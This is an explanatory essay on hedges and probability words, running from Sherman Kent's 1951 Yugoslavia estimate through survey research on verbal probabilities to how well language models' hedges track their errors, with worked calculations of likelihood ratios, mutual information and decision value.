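# Hedge inflation and the information value of machine uncertainty words

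## Background: hedges, probability words and the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "perhaps", "I think" or "it is likely that". People hedge often, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Readers have to judge how much less to trust a claim because it is hedged. Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and the best-known case is a US estimate on Yugoslavia from March 1951.

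Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, had broken with Moscow in 1948, and by early 1951 the neighbouring Soviet satellites (Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Albania) were building up their armies. Washington wanted to know whether they would attack, so the intelligence agencies prepared a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement for senior officials. In the 13 February draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951), the drafters wrote that the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked", and that recent signs neither proved nor disproved an intention to launch one. By the revised draft of 20 February, they had changed this to say that an attack "must be considered a serious possibility". They kept the phrase in the final text of 20 March but softened "must" to "should". A CIA briefing paper from the same spring, *YUGOSLAVIA*, reproduces the whole paragraph, in which the drafters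 offer three guesses at the Kremlin's thinking, each using "may", admit that they cannot tell which is right, and then give their judgement.

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay of 1964, recalled what happened next. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the drafting. A few days after publication, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the authors had had in mind. About 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, Kent said. This jolted the chairman, who with his staff had assumed something very considerably lower. Kent then put the question to his colleagues on the board. The lowest answer was about 20%, the highest 80%, and the rest fell in between. (These figures come from Kent's memory, some thirteen years on, and the estimate itself contained no numbers to check them against.)

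The disagreement among the authors shook Kent more than the misunderstanding with the readers. About twenty specialists had worked on the text and the board had approved it, but they had agreed only on the wording, not on what it meant. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, and Kent wondered whether the other twenty-eight had the same problem.

The agencies kept using the phrase after Kent's conversation at the State Department. Weeks later, on 4 May, they issued the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which listed new evidence, including a Bulgarian tank division and four infantry divisions along the Yugoslav border. The review concluded that this evidence gave "added emphasis" to the finding that an attack was a serious possibility. A reader could not tell whether the odds had risen from 20% to 30%, from 65% to 75%, or hardly at all.

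### Four kinds of hedge

The key sentence of the estimate contained three kinds of hedge: "we believe", "indicates" and "serious possibility". Chatbot answers often contain a fourth kind. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a certain bridge opened.

- A probability word places the claim somewhere on the scale from impossible to certain: "The bridge probably opened in 1932."
- A commitment phrase describes the speaker's attitude to the claim: "I think the bridge opened in 1932."
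- An evidence phrase points to where the claim comes from, or to how things look: "The bridge reportedly opened in 1932."
- A general disclaimer covers the whole answer: "I can make mistakes, so please check important details."

Linguists make similar distinctions. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) draws on a 1982 study by Prince and colleagues, who separated approximators such as "sort of", which make the content of a claim less exact, from shields such as "I think" and "according to her estimates", which change the speaker's relation to it. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), an early study of how such expressions affect language models, uses much the same classes. Approximators matter less here because a speaker can make an inexact claim, such as "The bridge is about 500 metres long", with full confidence.

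Researchers who count hedges in model output define the category differently. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts "probably", "I think", "seems to", "roughly" and "often" together. The word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) separates evidence verbs from probability adverbs and omits "I think". A model that opened every answer with "I think" would look heavily hedged by the first count and unhedged by the second, so a hedging rate means little without its word list.

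Counting hedges with even a good word list will produce errors, because the same words hedge in one exchange and not in another. The philosopher Peter van Elswyk shows this in *Hedged testimony* by changing only the question. "I think it opened in 1932" is a hedged answer to "When did the bridge open?" but a plain statement of the speaker's opinion in reply to "When do you think the bridge opened?"

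Probability words are the easiest of these to give a number, since they already mark a position on a scale, and Kent later drew up a short table of odds for them. He made an exception for "possible", which he wanted to keep, without any adjective, for important events on which nobody could put odds.

Commitment phrases such as "we believe" stand for a number only by convention. Kent listed "we believe" as a synonym of "probable", at about 75%. He noticed that if "likely" also means 75%, then "we believe it likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, which hardly any writer intends. He ruled that in such a pair "we believe" does not change the odds given by the probability word.

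"Reportedly" does not indicate any particular probability. Kent's colleagues handled scores of reports a day, which by his account ranged from almost certainly true to almost certainly nonsense, so the word is useful only to a reader who knows how reliable the source is. "It seems" is worse in one respect, because the writer does not even say to whom it seems so.

A general disclaimer could state an error rate for whole answers (for example, that one in ten contains an error), but it would not help the reader choose which sentence to check, because it would apply equally to every sentence. Kent's office also used general warnings, on studies of things that nobody could properly estimate. It overprinted one set of tables in red with an instruction not to use them without the accompanying cautions. Those documents were rare, and the red ink set them apart from ordinary estimates, whereas a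 disclaimer under every chatbot answer does not distinguish one answer from another.

A researcher can also get a number for any phrase without asking what it means. For "reportedly", the researcher would collect the sentences in which a model uses the word and count how many are true. The number is accurate only as long as the model keeps using the word the same way.

### What a speaker may be reporting

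Much of the trouble comes from speakers using the same words to report the chance that a claim is true, the quality of the evidence for it, or their own wish not to be blamed if it turns out false.

The same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Someone who knows nothing about a foreign court case might also put the defendant's chances at 50%, but a single newspaper article could move that to 90%. Kent found that some people in the US government used probability words to describe the odds, while others used them to describe the evidence. Photo-interpreters called a site's function "probable" when the evidence for it was strong and other functions looked quite doubtful. Kent, who defined the word by odds, reckoned that their "probable" corresponded to his "almost certain".

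Kent wrote that analysts faced with a difficult estimate look for an expression that conveys a definite meaning and yet "absolves us completely of the responsibility". He counted "serious possibility" among these expressions and considered "apparently" and "seems" similar.

Van Elswyk accepts that people hedge to reduce their responsibility for what they say, but denies that this can be the purpose of hedging. If hedges did nothing else, hearers would gain nothing from them. They would have less recourse when a claim proved false, and some reason to suspect deception, so they would stop giving hedged claims any weight, and speakers would then have no reason to hedge. Van Elswyk concludes that hedging must also benefit hearers, and argues that it does so by warning them of risk. A plain statement signals that the speaker knows, and a hedge such as "I guess" or "probably" replaces that signal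 with a weaker one. Without hedges, a speaker who was less than sure would have to mislead or keep quiet.

This is a plausible account of why hedging persists among people, but it doesn't limit how much any one speaker overuses hedges. Van Elswyk's proposed norm requires speakers to be in the position they signal, which rules out overclaiming but allows understatement. Someone who knows a thing also thinks it, so a speaker who is certain can say "I think" without breaking the norm, even though this gives the hearer less reason to believe the claim than the speaker could have given.

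It is also a social norm, which people maintain by blaming those who break it and remembering who did. It is doubtful how far this applies to a language model. The company that built the model is the one with a reputation or a lawsuit to worry about, and any regularity in the model's hedges has to come from training.

### Calibration, and where a model's confidence comes from

No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951. This doesn't refute either Kent's 65% or his colleague's 20%, because an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three. Testing stated probabilities takes many claims. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out to be true. If a model marks 200 of its answers as 70% likely to be right, about 140 of them should be right. If only 100 are, the model is overconfident at that level. A word such as "likely" can be tested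 this way only once somebody has attached a number or a range to it. Until then, nobody can show that the writer was wrong, which is part of the appeal of vague words.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 experiment in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases like "it appears" in 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Even if all the hedged answers had been wrong, the hedges would have flagged only about one error in nine.

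Whether a hedge matches the model's own confidence is a separate question. To study it, a researcher needs an estimate of that confidence from a source other than the hedge, and there are three usual sources.

One is the model's token probabilities. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, put multiple-choice questions to their models, took the probabilities $p$ of the four answer letters, and rescaled them to sum to 1. The confidence $c$ is the largest of the four:

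$$c = \max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \frac{p_k}{p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D}$$

If a model answering a multiple-choice question gives a probability of 0.42 to B and 0.18 to the other three letters together, its confidence in B is 0.42 / 0.60, or 70%. Open-ended answers have no letters, so researchers may average the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, but this average also reflects uncertainty about wording. A model can be confident of the year 1932 and still split its probability between "opened" and "was completed". The companies behind commercial models also often do not give outsiders these probabilities.

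Another measure of confidence is agreement between repeated samples. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Terranova and colleagues drew ten samples per question and took the share of the most common answer. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) score longer answers sentence by sentence. They generate more answers to the same question, have a second language model judge which of these contradict the sentence, and subtract the contradicting share from 1. If three of ten answers contradict the sentence, its confidence is 0.7. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes a lot of computation, and a model that makes the same mistake in every sample gets a perfect score.

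The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for a number. Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages tend to be multiples of five. Some confidence figures, whether from stated numbers or from hedges, fell below 25% on questions with only four options, which makes little sense for the option a model picked as the best.

Terranova and colleagues tested how closely these confidence estimates matched accuracy in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM families. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a score of 0 means perfect calibration. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated samples and then stated numbers. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text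 predictor into an assistant, improved the calibration of stated numbers but worsened that of token probabilities and repeated samples.

The ranking did not hold for open-ended questions, which the team tested on a few models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The average gap for token probabilities was 0.537, slightly worse than the 0.490 for confidence inferred from the models' own hedges, and both are very poor. The largest commercial models may do better. Still, "internal confidence", the usual name for what researchers infer from token probabilities or repeated samples, is an estimate that depends on the method and the kind of question. A hedge can match that confidence and still mislead if the confidence is misplaced.

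Kent also warned against overusing hedges. An analyst who writes "possible" to flag a serious danger hopes the reader will start planning for it, but the reader may not if the analyst has "dulled him by citing a lot of 'possibles'" of no real consequence. Hedge inflation, which is not an established technical term, here means a rise in the use of hedges on claims that do not need them, which lowers what a reader can learn from each hedge. Whether it occurs in language models' writing, and whether anyone can do much about it, depends on how people and models interpret the words, how much the words tell a reader about whether a claim is true, why hedges multiply, and whether fixed definitions like those Kent wanted make a difference.

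## What people take probability words to mean

Kent's colleagues meant anything from 20% to 80% by "serious possibility", but that was only one phrase and a handful of people. Researchers have since asked students, doctors, patients and intelligence officers what dozens of probability words mean. Most have asked for the single number, from 0 to 100%, that a word such as "likely" expresses. Someone who answers 70% may feel that 65% or 80% would be just as accurate, so other researchers ask for a range, from the lowest to the highest probability for which the word is acceptable.

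A range doesn't show how well a word fits each probability within it. A reader who accepts "likely" for anything between 55% and 95% may find that it fits 75% very well but barely fits 55%. A membership function is a curve that records these differences by giving each probability a score from 0 (the word does not fit at all) to 1 (the word fits perfectly). The scores need not add up to 1.

### A curve for "likely"

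Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, obtained such curves without asking participants for numbers. They showed probabilities as spinners, discs with coloured sectors under an imaginary pointer. In each trial, a participant saw a word and two spinners and judged which spinner the word described better, and by how much.

Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, used the same method with 20 graduate students. Each student saw a word at the top of a computer screen, above two spinners, and used a joystick to move an arrow towards the spinner whose chance of landing on yellow fit the word better. Students moved the arrow further when the difference in fit was bigger. Each word had six probabilities, which made 15 pairs of spinners to compare.

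For example, suppose a student compares three spinners, with chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, in pairs to judge which one "likely" describes better. In each comparison, a spinner gets a score between −1 (the arrow went all the way to the other spinner) and 1 (all the way to this one). The 70% spinner scores 0.8 against 50% and 0.4 against 90%, while 90% scores 0.4 against 50%. A spinner's value is its average score, counting a zero for the comparison with itself, so 70% gets 0.4, 90% gets 0 and 50% gets −0.4. Rescaling these values to run from 0 to 1 gives the curve, which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 70% and 0.5 at 90%.

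With more spinners, a typical curve of how well "likely" fits each chance might stay near 0 up to about 45%, climb steeply through the 60s, peak between 70% and 80%, and fall towards 100%, where "almost certain" fits better. But many people's curves never fall. Of the 40 curves Rapoport and colleagues drew for "likely" and "probable", 20 had a single peak and 17 kept rising up to 95%, the highest chance shown. People whose curves keep rising consider a 95% chance a perfect example of something likely, while those whose curves peak earlier would think the word too weak for it.

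There are two natural ways to get a single number out of a curve. One is to take the peak. The other, which Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, describe, is to average the probabilities $p_i$, weighting each by its score $\mu(p_i)$:

$$W = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mu(p_i)}{\sum_i \mu(p_i)}$$

In the three-spinner example, the peak is 70%, but the weighted average is (0.5 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 77%. A survey that uses the peak and one that uses the weighted average could therefore produce different numbers for a person whose understanding of "likely" had not changed.

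The curves capture something real about how people use the words. Wallsten and colleagues used them to predict separate judgements, in which participants saw one spinner and chose between two words, and the predictions held up well. The width of a curve is less reliable than its shape. When Rapoport and colleagues had students rate one spinner at a time, the curves kept roughly the same shape, but about half were higher nearly everywhere, which would make the words look vaguer.

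### How far people agree

*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's article published directly after Kent's 1964 essay on the same problem, reported a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The full questionnaire listed 41 expressions, and respondents gave each one a chance from 0 to 100 in steps of ten or marked it "Not Applicable". Sixteen of the 41 met Wark's standard for an agreed meaning, which required at least 70% of respondents to come within 10 points of the most common answer and fewer than 20% to mark the expression as not applicable.

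| Expression | Analysts' commonest answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' commonest answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Might | 50% | 66% | 50% | 59% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

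The policy officers generally gave lower numbers than the analysts. "Serious possibility" was an exception. They gave it higher numbers, the reverse of what Kent had found at the State Department in 1951. For some words, including "seems" and "reportedly", a fifth or more of respondents refused to put the word on the scale, which fits the view that evidence phrases are a different kind of hedge.

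Wark's standard was lenient, because two readers can each be within 10 points of the most common answer and still be 20 points apart. Wark acknowledged that people who objected to putting numbers on words may not have returned the form. Single words also met the standard more often than expressions in sentences did. Of 20 judgements about expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents, only five met it, though Wark conceded that some of the sentences were long enough to confuse people.

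*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) made a much wider comparison, collecting the average numbers that 20 studies had found for 52 expressions. Most respondents were students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the questions and settings differed. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding a word such as "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%, and if "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means about 10%. They concluded that the meanings might be stable enough to codify, except for "possible".

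However, the average reading of a word can be stable across studies even when people disagree a lot about what it means. If half the people in one study read "likely" as 55% and half as 85%, the average is 70%, and a second study with the same split will also average 70%. That stability doesn't help a patient reading a doctor's letter, who may take "likely" to mean something far from 70%.

Later work found that even the averages were less stable. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 articles from 1967 to 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people, and analysed the 35 expressions that at least four of the articles had tested. The pooled averages were spread fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. Each of the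 other six had been tested in only four studies, which is very few for detecting such differences.

Vogel and colleagues still cautiously describe their list as a common lexicon. Their result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, since a difference of a few points between two large samples can be statistically significant but modest. But the 7% figure for "impossible", which Mosteller and Youtz had put at 1%, is a reason to interpret such numbers carefully. Few people can think that impossible things happen one time in fourteen, so the higher figure probably partly reflects careless answers, loose everyday usage or the way some studies asked the question.

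### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one

If people gave random answers to these questions, their numbers would differ from each other's and also from their own a week later. In fact most people are fairly consistent. Rapoport and colleagues repeated the whole procedure after a day or two, and each student's second set of curves correlated with the first at 0.86 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *Communicating probabilistic information to cancer patients*, patients put numbers on words twice, a week apart. Their answers agreed well over time, yet every word drew widely different numbers from different patients. (The interviewer also made a large difference, so some of the spread comes from whoever is asking.)

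People can disagree widely about what a probability word means. Vogel and colleagues note that in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz collected numbers for "likely" that ran from 50% to 95%. People also choose different words. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which 20 people, free to choose their own phrases, used 111 different ones to describe 11 spinners.

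A person can use a phrase consistently over time and still use it imprecisely. Each of the same 20 people used a given phrase for a fairly wide range of spinners, and in about half of the cases the spread within one person was larger than the differences between people. When Wallsten and colleagues asked for plain numerical ranges, the typical width was about 10 points for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible".

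A reader who deals with the same speaker for years could learn, within limits, what that speaker means by "likely". With a new speaker, the reader has to guess, and tends to guess towards the middle. In two experiments that Wallsten and Budescu cite, people who received a forecast in words took it to be closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, cites evidence that people's sense of having understood each other is unrelated to whether they have.

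### Why "possible" divides readers

"Possible" is the worst of the common words in nearly every study because it has two ordinary meanings, both described by Kent. In the first, a thing is possible if it is neither certain nor ruled out, so the word covers almost the whole scale. In the second, it is the bottom step in the series "certain, probable, possible" and means a fairly low chance, below 40%, 30% or 20%.

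People who use "possibly" to mean a particular likelihood can put a number on it, perhaps 25%. People who use it to mean only that something could happen have no good answer, and many will choose the middle of the scale. Wark's scoring could also move answers to the middle, because it recorded the mean when a respondent marked several adjacent figures. Kent's own range of 10% to 90% would have become 50%. Some of the analysts who appear to have read "possibly" as an even chance may therefore not have meant that.

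People can call the same odds both "possible" and "almost impossible". In a classroom exercise, Teigen (2025), in *The two faces of probability*, described to students a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. Asked to complete "In this lottery, it is possible to win ...", 80% of them wrote $1,000. They also wrote $1,000 for "it is almost impossible to win ...", so both phrases described a chance of one in a thousand.

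### The same word about different events

Readers also adjust a word's meaning to fit what they already believe about the event. Wallsten and Budescu report that people take "probable" to mean a higher probability for snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. Professional weather forecasters did something similar with "chance", even though their own service had defined it as 30% to 50% for rain. On average, they took it to mean 39% for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% for life-threatening effects from a flu shot.

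If a stranger's "chance" could mean anything from 10% to 50%, a reader who knows that dangerous reactions are rare has good reason to assume a figure near the low end. But a speaker who also knows they are rare has already allowed for that in choosing the word, so the reader's adjustment counts it twice.

Evidence is mixed on whether the seriousness of an outcome changes how people interpret a probability word. Wallsten and Budescu cite a 1990 study by Weber and Hilton in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the medical consequence was worse. Serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, which should lower the numbers people give, so the two influences are hard to separate. The study of cancer patients used two scenarios and found no effect of context on the numbers.

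Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) explain the effect of severity by tact. People say "you might be misinformed" when they are sure that the other person is wrong. A patient who hears that a grave complication is "possible" may likewise suspect that the doctor is softening bad news, and so raise their estimate of its probability. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment on such softening, in which a friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing value. People who wanted to spare the friend's feelings were more likely to call this "a small probability" than people who only wanted to inform. But in some exchanges the listeners took the softened words at face value and judged the worse outcomes to be less probable. Whether severity raises or lowers the listener's estimate therefore seems to depend on whether the listener recognises the tact.

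People may interpret "likely" differently when it describes a quantity. Teigen and colleagues showed people a distribution of possible costs for a highway. A central band of 100 to 110 million had a 16% chance, and 79% of participants called it likely. Few said the same of the costs at either end, which also had a 16% chance. People seem to call a cost "likely" when it is typical, whatever its probability, so the probability they take "likely" to mean in "it is likely to rain" may not apply to "it is likely to cost 105 million".

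### Words that point towards an event or away from it

"There is a small chance that the treatment will work" and "it is doubtful that the treatment will work" may describe the same odds but leave different impressions. Teigen calls this directionality. Expressions such as "possible" and "a chance" draw attention to the event happening, while expressions such as "doubtful" and "not certain" draw attention to it not happening.

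Teigen invented two forecasters to show that direction is separate from probability. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, and two-thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right.

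Teigen and Brun later tested this by asking people to continue sentences after "because". After "it is possible that oil prices will go up, because ...", people gave reasons for a rise, such as growing demand. After "it is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because ...", they gave reasons against one, such as new oil fields. Even when people disagree about what probability a phrase expresses, they mostly agree on whether it points to reasons for or against the outcome.

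A phrase's direction, positive or negative, also affects what people do. In Teigen and Brun's experiments, people favoured a treatment with "some possibility" of helping and turned down one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain". Dhami and Mandel cite a similar finding, in which people were more willing to recommend a treatment described with a positive phrase than one described with a negative phrase, even though they took the positive phrase to mean a lower probability.

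Kent noted this difficulty in a footnote. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that something important is true. In Kent's table, 30% corresponds to "probably not", with "improbable" and "unlikely" as synonyms. But Kent saw that a reader told "it is improbable" would think it much less likely than the analyst did.

The later research gives two reasons for this. First, "unlikely" is further below 50% than "likely" is above it. Both groups in Wark's survey most often put "unlikely" at 20%, and Reagan and colleagues found that negative expressions, except for phrases with "chance", lie further from 50% than the matching positive ones. When a writer calls a 30% chance "unlikely", readers will therefore tend to put it about ten points too low. Second, even a reader who took "improbable" to mean exactly 30% would be thinking about why the thing is not so.

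A positive word would solve the second problem, but none is obvious. No expression in Wark's survey had 30% or 40% as its most common answer. "Some slight chance" came out at 10%, and the next positive expressions, such as "may" and "possibly", were at 50%. Kent advised using a few more words, such as "probably not, but the chance is too large to ignore". "A 30% chance" is shorter, and it would also keep the reader's mind on the event, because Dhami and Mandel report that numbers act like positive words in this respect. The drawback is that positive wording about a risk makes people take more precautions, including against things that never happen.

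### Giving words and receiving numbers

Most people still prefer words when they are the ones speaking. In a 1993 survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu report, 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, but 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. About a third held both preferences, and almost nobody held the opposite pair. Respondents found words easier and more natural to give, and numbers more precise to receive. An earlier study found the same division between doctors and their patients.

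Speakers' preference for words over numbers is weaker when the stakes are high. Dhami and Mandel found that doctors are less inclined to use words for a drug's more severe side effects, and that people are more willing to give numbers when the uncertainty comes from known frequencies. Some recent studies find that readers like to have the word and the number together.

People who defend probability words usually argue that a precise number would misrepresent a vague opinion. An analyst with three doubtful reports has no exact probability in mind, so writing "65%" would suggest a calculation that nobody had made. Wallsten and Budescu offer some support for this argument. Words let people express a weak leaning, but when they had to state their confidence in numbers, they used the middle of the scale more than they did with words, which may mean that some of them used 50% to say they did not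 know.

A probability word's vagueness comes mostly from the word itself, so it tells the reader little about the evidence. "Likely" is equally vague whether the speaker has seen something happen in 700 of 1,000 cases or is guessing. A numerical range such as "between 40% and 90%" is more informative because it shows both roughly where the probability lies and how uncertain the speaker is about it. A plain statement about the evidence also helps, such as "about 65%, but from three doubtful reports".

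Ranges also have drawbacks. Dhami and Mandel describe readers who took the top of the range as the correct value, and others who based their decision on the bottom. In one study, nearly half of the participants who saw a range put off deciding in order to get more information, even though waiting was costly.

In experiments, people also decide better with probability words than the words' vagueness might lead one to expect. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, people bidding for lotteries won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less when they saw the chances as numbers rather than words. These participants had supplied the words themselves, so the experiment could not measure the effect of disagreement between speaker and reader. But other experiments used a separate forecaster and decision-maker, and most of those found no average difference between words and numbers.

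That result is less reassuring for any single decision, because the choices people made from words varied somewhat more. People also ranked gambles more by the chance of winning when given numbers and more by the size of the prize when given words. The two habits happened to lead to about equally good results across the gambles in the experiment, but they would not in a case where the odds mattered most. Dhami and Mandel report that people average and multiply probabilities less accurately in words than in numbers, and that a reader given two forecasts in words tends to treat each as adding to the other and ends with a more extreme estimate than either.

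The defence therefore justifies refusing to give a falsely exact number, but it does not show that "likely" is better than a range or a rough figure with a reason.

### Ranking claims without agreeing on numbers

People agree much more about which of two probability words is stronger than about what number each word stands for. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and Mosteller, 1986) compared the numbers that medical professionals gave to seven expressions with the numbers from an earlier study. The numbers differed, but the order of the expressions was the same. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison of British, Greek and Malaysian respondents in which the order of 23 expressions was fairly stable but the numbers differed considerably.

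"Possible" has no settled place in the order of probability words, and words such as "probable" and "likely" are too close to rank. The order can also change with the subject. If readers take "chance" to mean a higher probability for a sprained ankle than for a reaction to a flu shot, they may well rank a weak word about a common event above a stronger word about a rare one. The ranking is most reliable for a few words with clearly different meanings, used by one speaker about similar things.

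Where those conditions hold, a reader can decide which claims to check first without knowing the numbers. Suppose a speaker gives the opening dates of three bridges and says that one is "almost certainly" right, one is "probably" right and one is "unlikely" to be right. A reader with time to look up only one should choose the third, whether "probably" means 65% or 80%. But to decide whether the second date is safe to print without checking, the reader needs a number to compare with the risk of error they will accept.

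## When a hedge informs, and why blanket hedging removes the information

If a speaker says "probably" as often about right answers as about wrong ones, the word does not help a reader choose which answers to check, even if the reader knows exactly what the speaker means by it. The signal value of a hedge is how much a reader's estimate that a claim is true, or a decision based on the claim, improves when the reader knows whether and how the claim was hedged. Researchers measure it with a likelihood ratio, with mutual information, or by how much it reduces the losses of someone making a decision.

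Suppose three speakers give the same 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and differ only in which answers they hedge. The selective speaker hedges 24 of the wrong answers and 14 of the right ones. The inflated speaker hedges 29 of the wrong answers and 63 of the right ones. The blanket speaker hedges all 100. Checking an answer takes the reader 1 unit of effort and always shows whether it is right. Relying on a wrong answer does harm equal to 4 of those units.

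| | Selective | Inflated | Blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers hedged (of 30) | 24 | 29 | 30 |
| Right answers hedged (of 70) | 14 | 63 | 70 |
| Chance that a hedged answer is wrong | 63% | 32% | 30% |
| Chance that a plain answer is wrong | 10% | 12.5% | (no plain answers) |
| Likelihood ratio of a hedge | 4 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits per answer) | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Saving against checking everything | 38 | 4 | 0 |

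### Three measures

The likelihood ratio compares how often a speaker hedges wrong answers with how often the same speaker hedges right ones:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{hedged} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedged} \mid \text{right})}$$

The selective speaker hedges 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so a wrong answer is 4 times as likely to be hedged as a right one. The inflated speaker's rates are 97% and 90%, which gives a ratio of 1.08. A ratio of 1 means a hedge gives the reader no reason to change their mind.

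Doctors use the same ratio to judge diagnostic tests. According to a rough guide in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio between 2 and 5 means a small increase in the likelihood of disease, and a ratio above 10 means a large and often conclusive increase. By that standard, even the selective speaker's hedges are weak evidence. Real hedges can be weaker still. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to, a ratio of about 2.2.

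The reader multiplies the odds of an error before seeing the hedge by the ratio to get the odds afterwards. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, explains the same calculation for medical tests. The odds that one of the selective speaker's answers is wrong start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. A hedge multiplies them by 4, to 1.71, which is a 63% chance of an error. The ratio for a plain answer is 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25, which lowers the chance to about 10%. According to the guide, one advantage of a test's ratio is that it stays the same however common the disease is. This is less safe to assume about hedges, because a speaker may hedge differently on harder questions.

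Mutual information is the average reduction in the reader's uncertainty, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If $W$ is whether an answer is wrong and $M$ is whether the speaker hedged it, then

$$I(W;M) = H(W) - H(W \mid M)$$

where $H(W)$ is the uncertainty before the reader sees the marking and $H(W \mid M)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. An event with probability $p$ has an uncertainty of $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, so a 30% chance of error gives 0.881 bits. For the selective speaker, the figure is 0.949 bits for a hedged answer and 0.459 for a plain one. Weighting these by the 38 hedged and 62 plain answers gives 0.645, so the hedging is worth 0.236 bits per answer. Oddly, a hedge from this speaker leaves the reader less certain about that particular answer than before, since 63% is closer to an even chance than 30% is. The reduction comes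 from the plain answers.

The formula comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which deals with messages sent over noisy channels. In one of Shannon's examples, a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. Only 919 bits a second get through, rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Hedging is an attempt to supply that missing knowledge. Marking exactly the 30 wrong answers out of the hundred would take 0.881 bits per answer, or about 88 bits in total. The selective speaker's hedges supply about 24 of those 88 bits, the inflated speaker's about 1, and the blanket speaker's none.

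A reader with limited time may care more about what the hedges save. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out a method that meteorologists use for deciding whether a forecast is worth having. Without any forecast, the best a user can do is either always take precautions or never take them, whichever is cheaper. The value of the forecast is what it saves compared with that. For hedges, the saving is

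$$\min(NC,\ wL) - (hC + mL)$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $w$ the number of wrong ones, $h$ the number hedged, $m$ the number of wrong answers left plain, $C$ the cost of a check and $L$ the cost of relying on an error. In the example, checking everything costs 100 and checking nothing costs 120, so the baseline is 100. A reader who checks only the selective speaker's hedged answers pays 38 for the checks and 24 for the six errors among the plain answers, a total of 62. The same policy with the inflated speaker costs 92 + 4, or 96. Perfect hedging would cost 30, so the selective speaker's hedges achieve just over half of the possible saving of 70.

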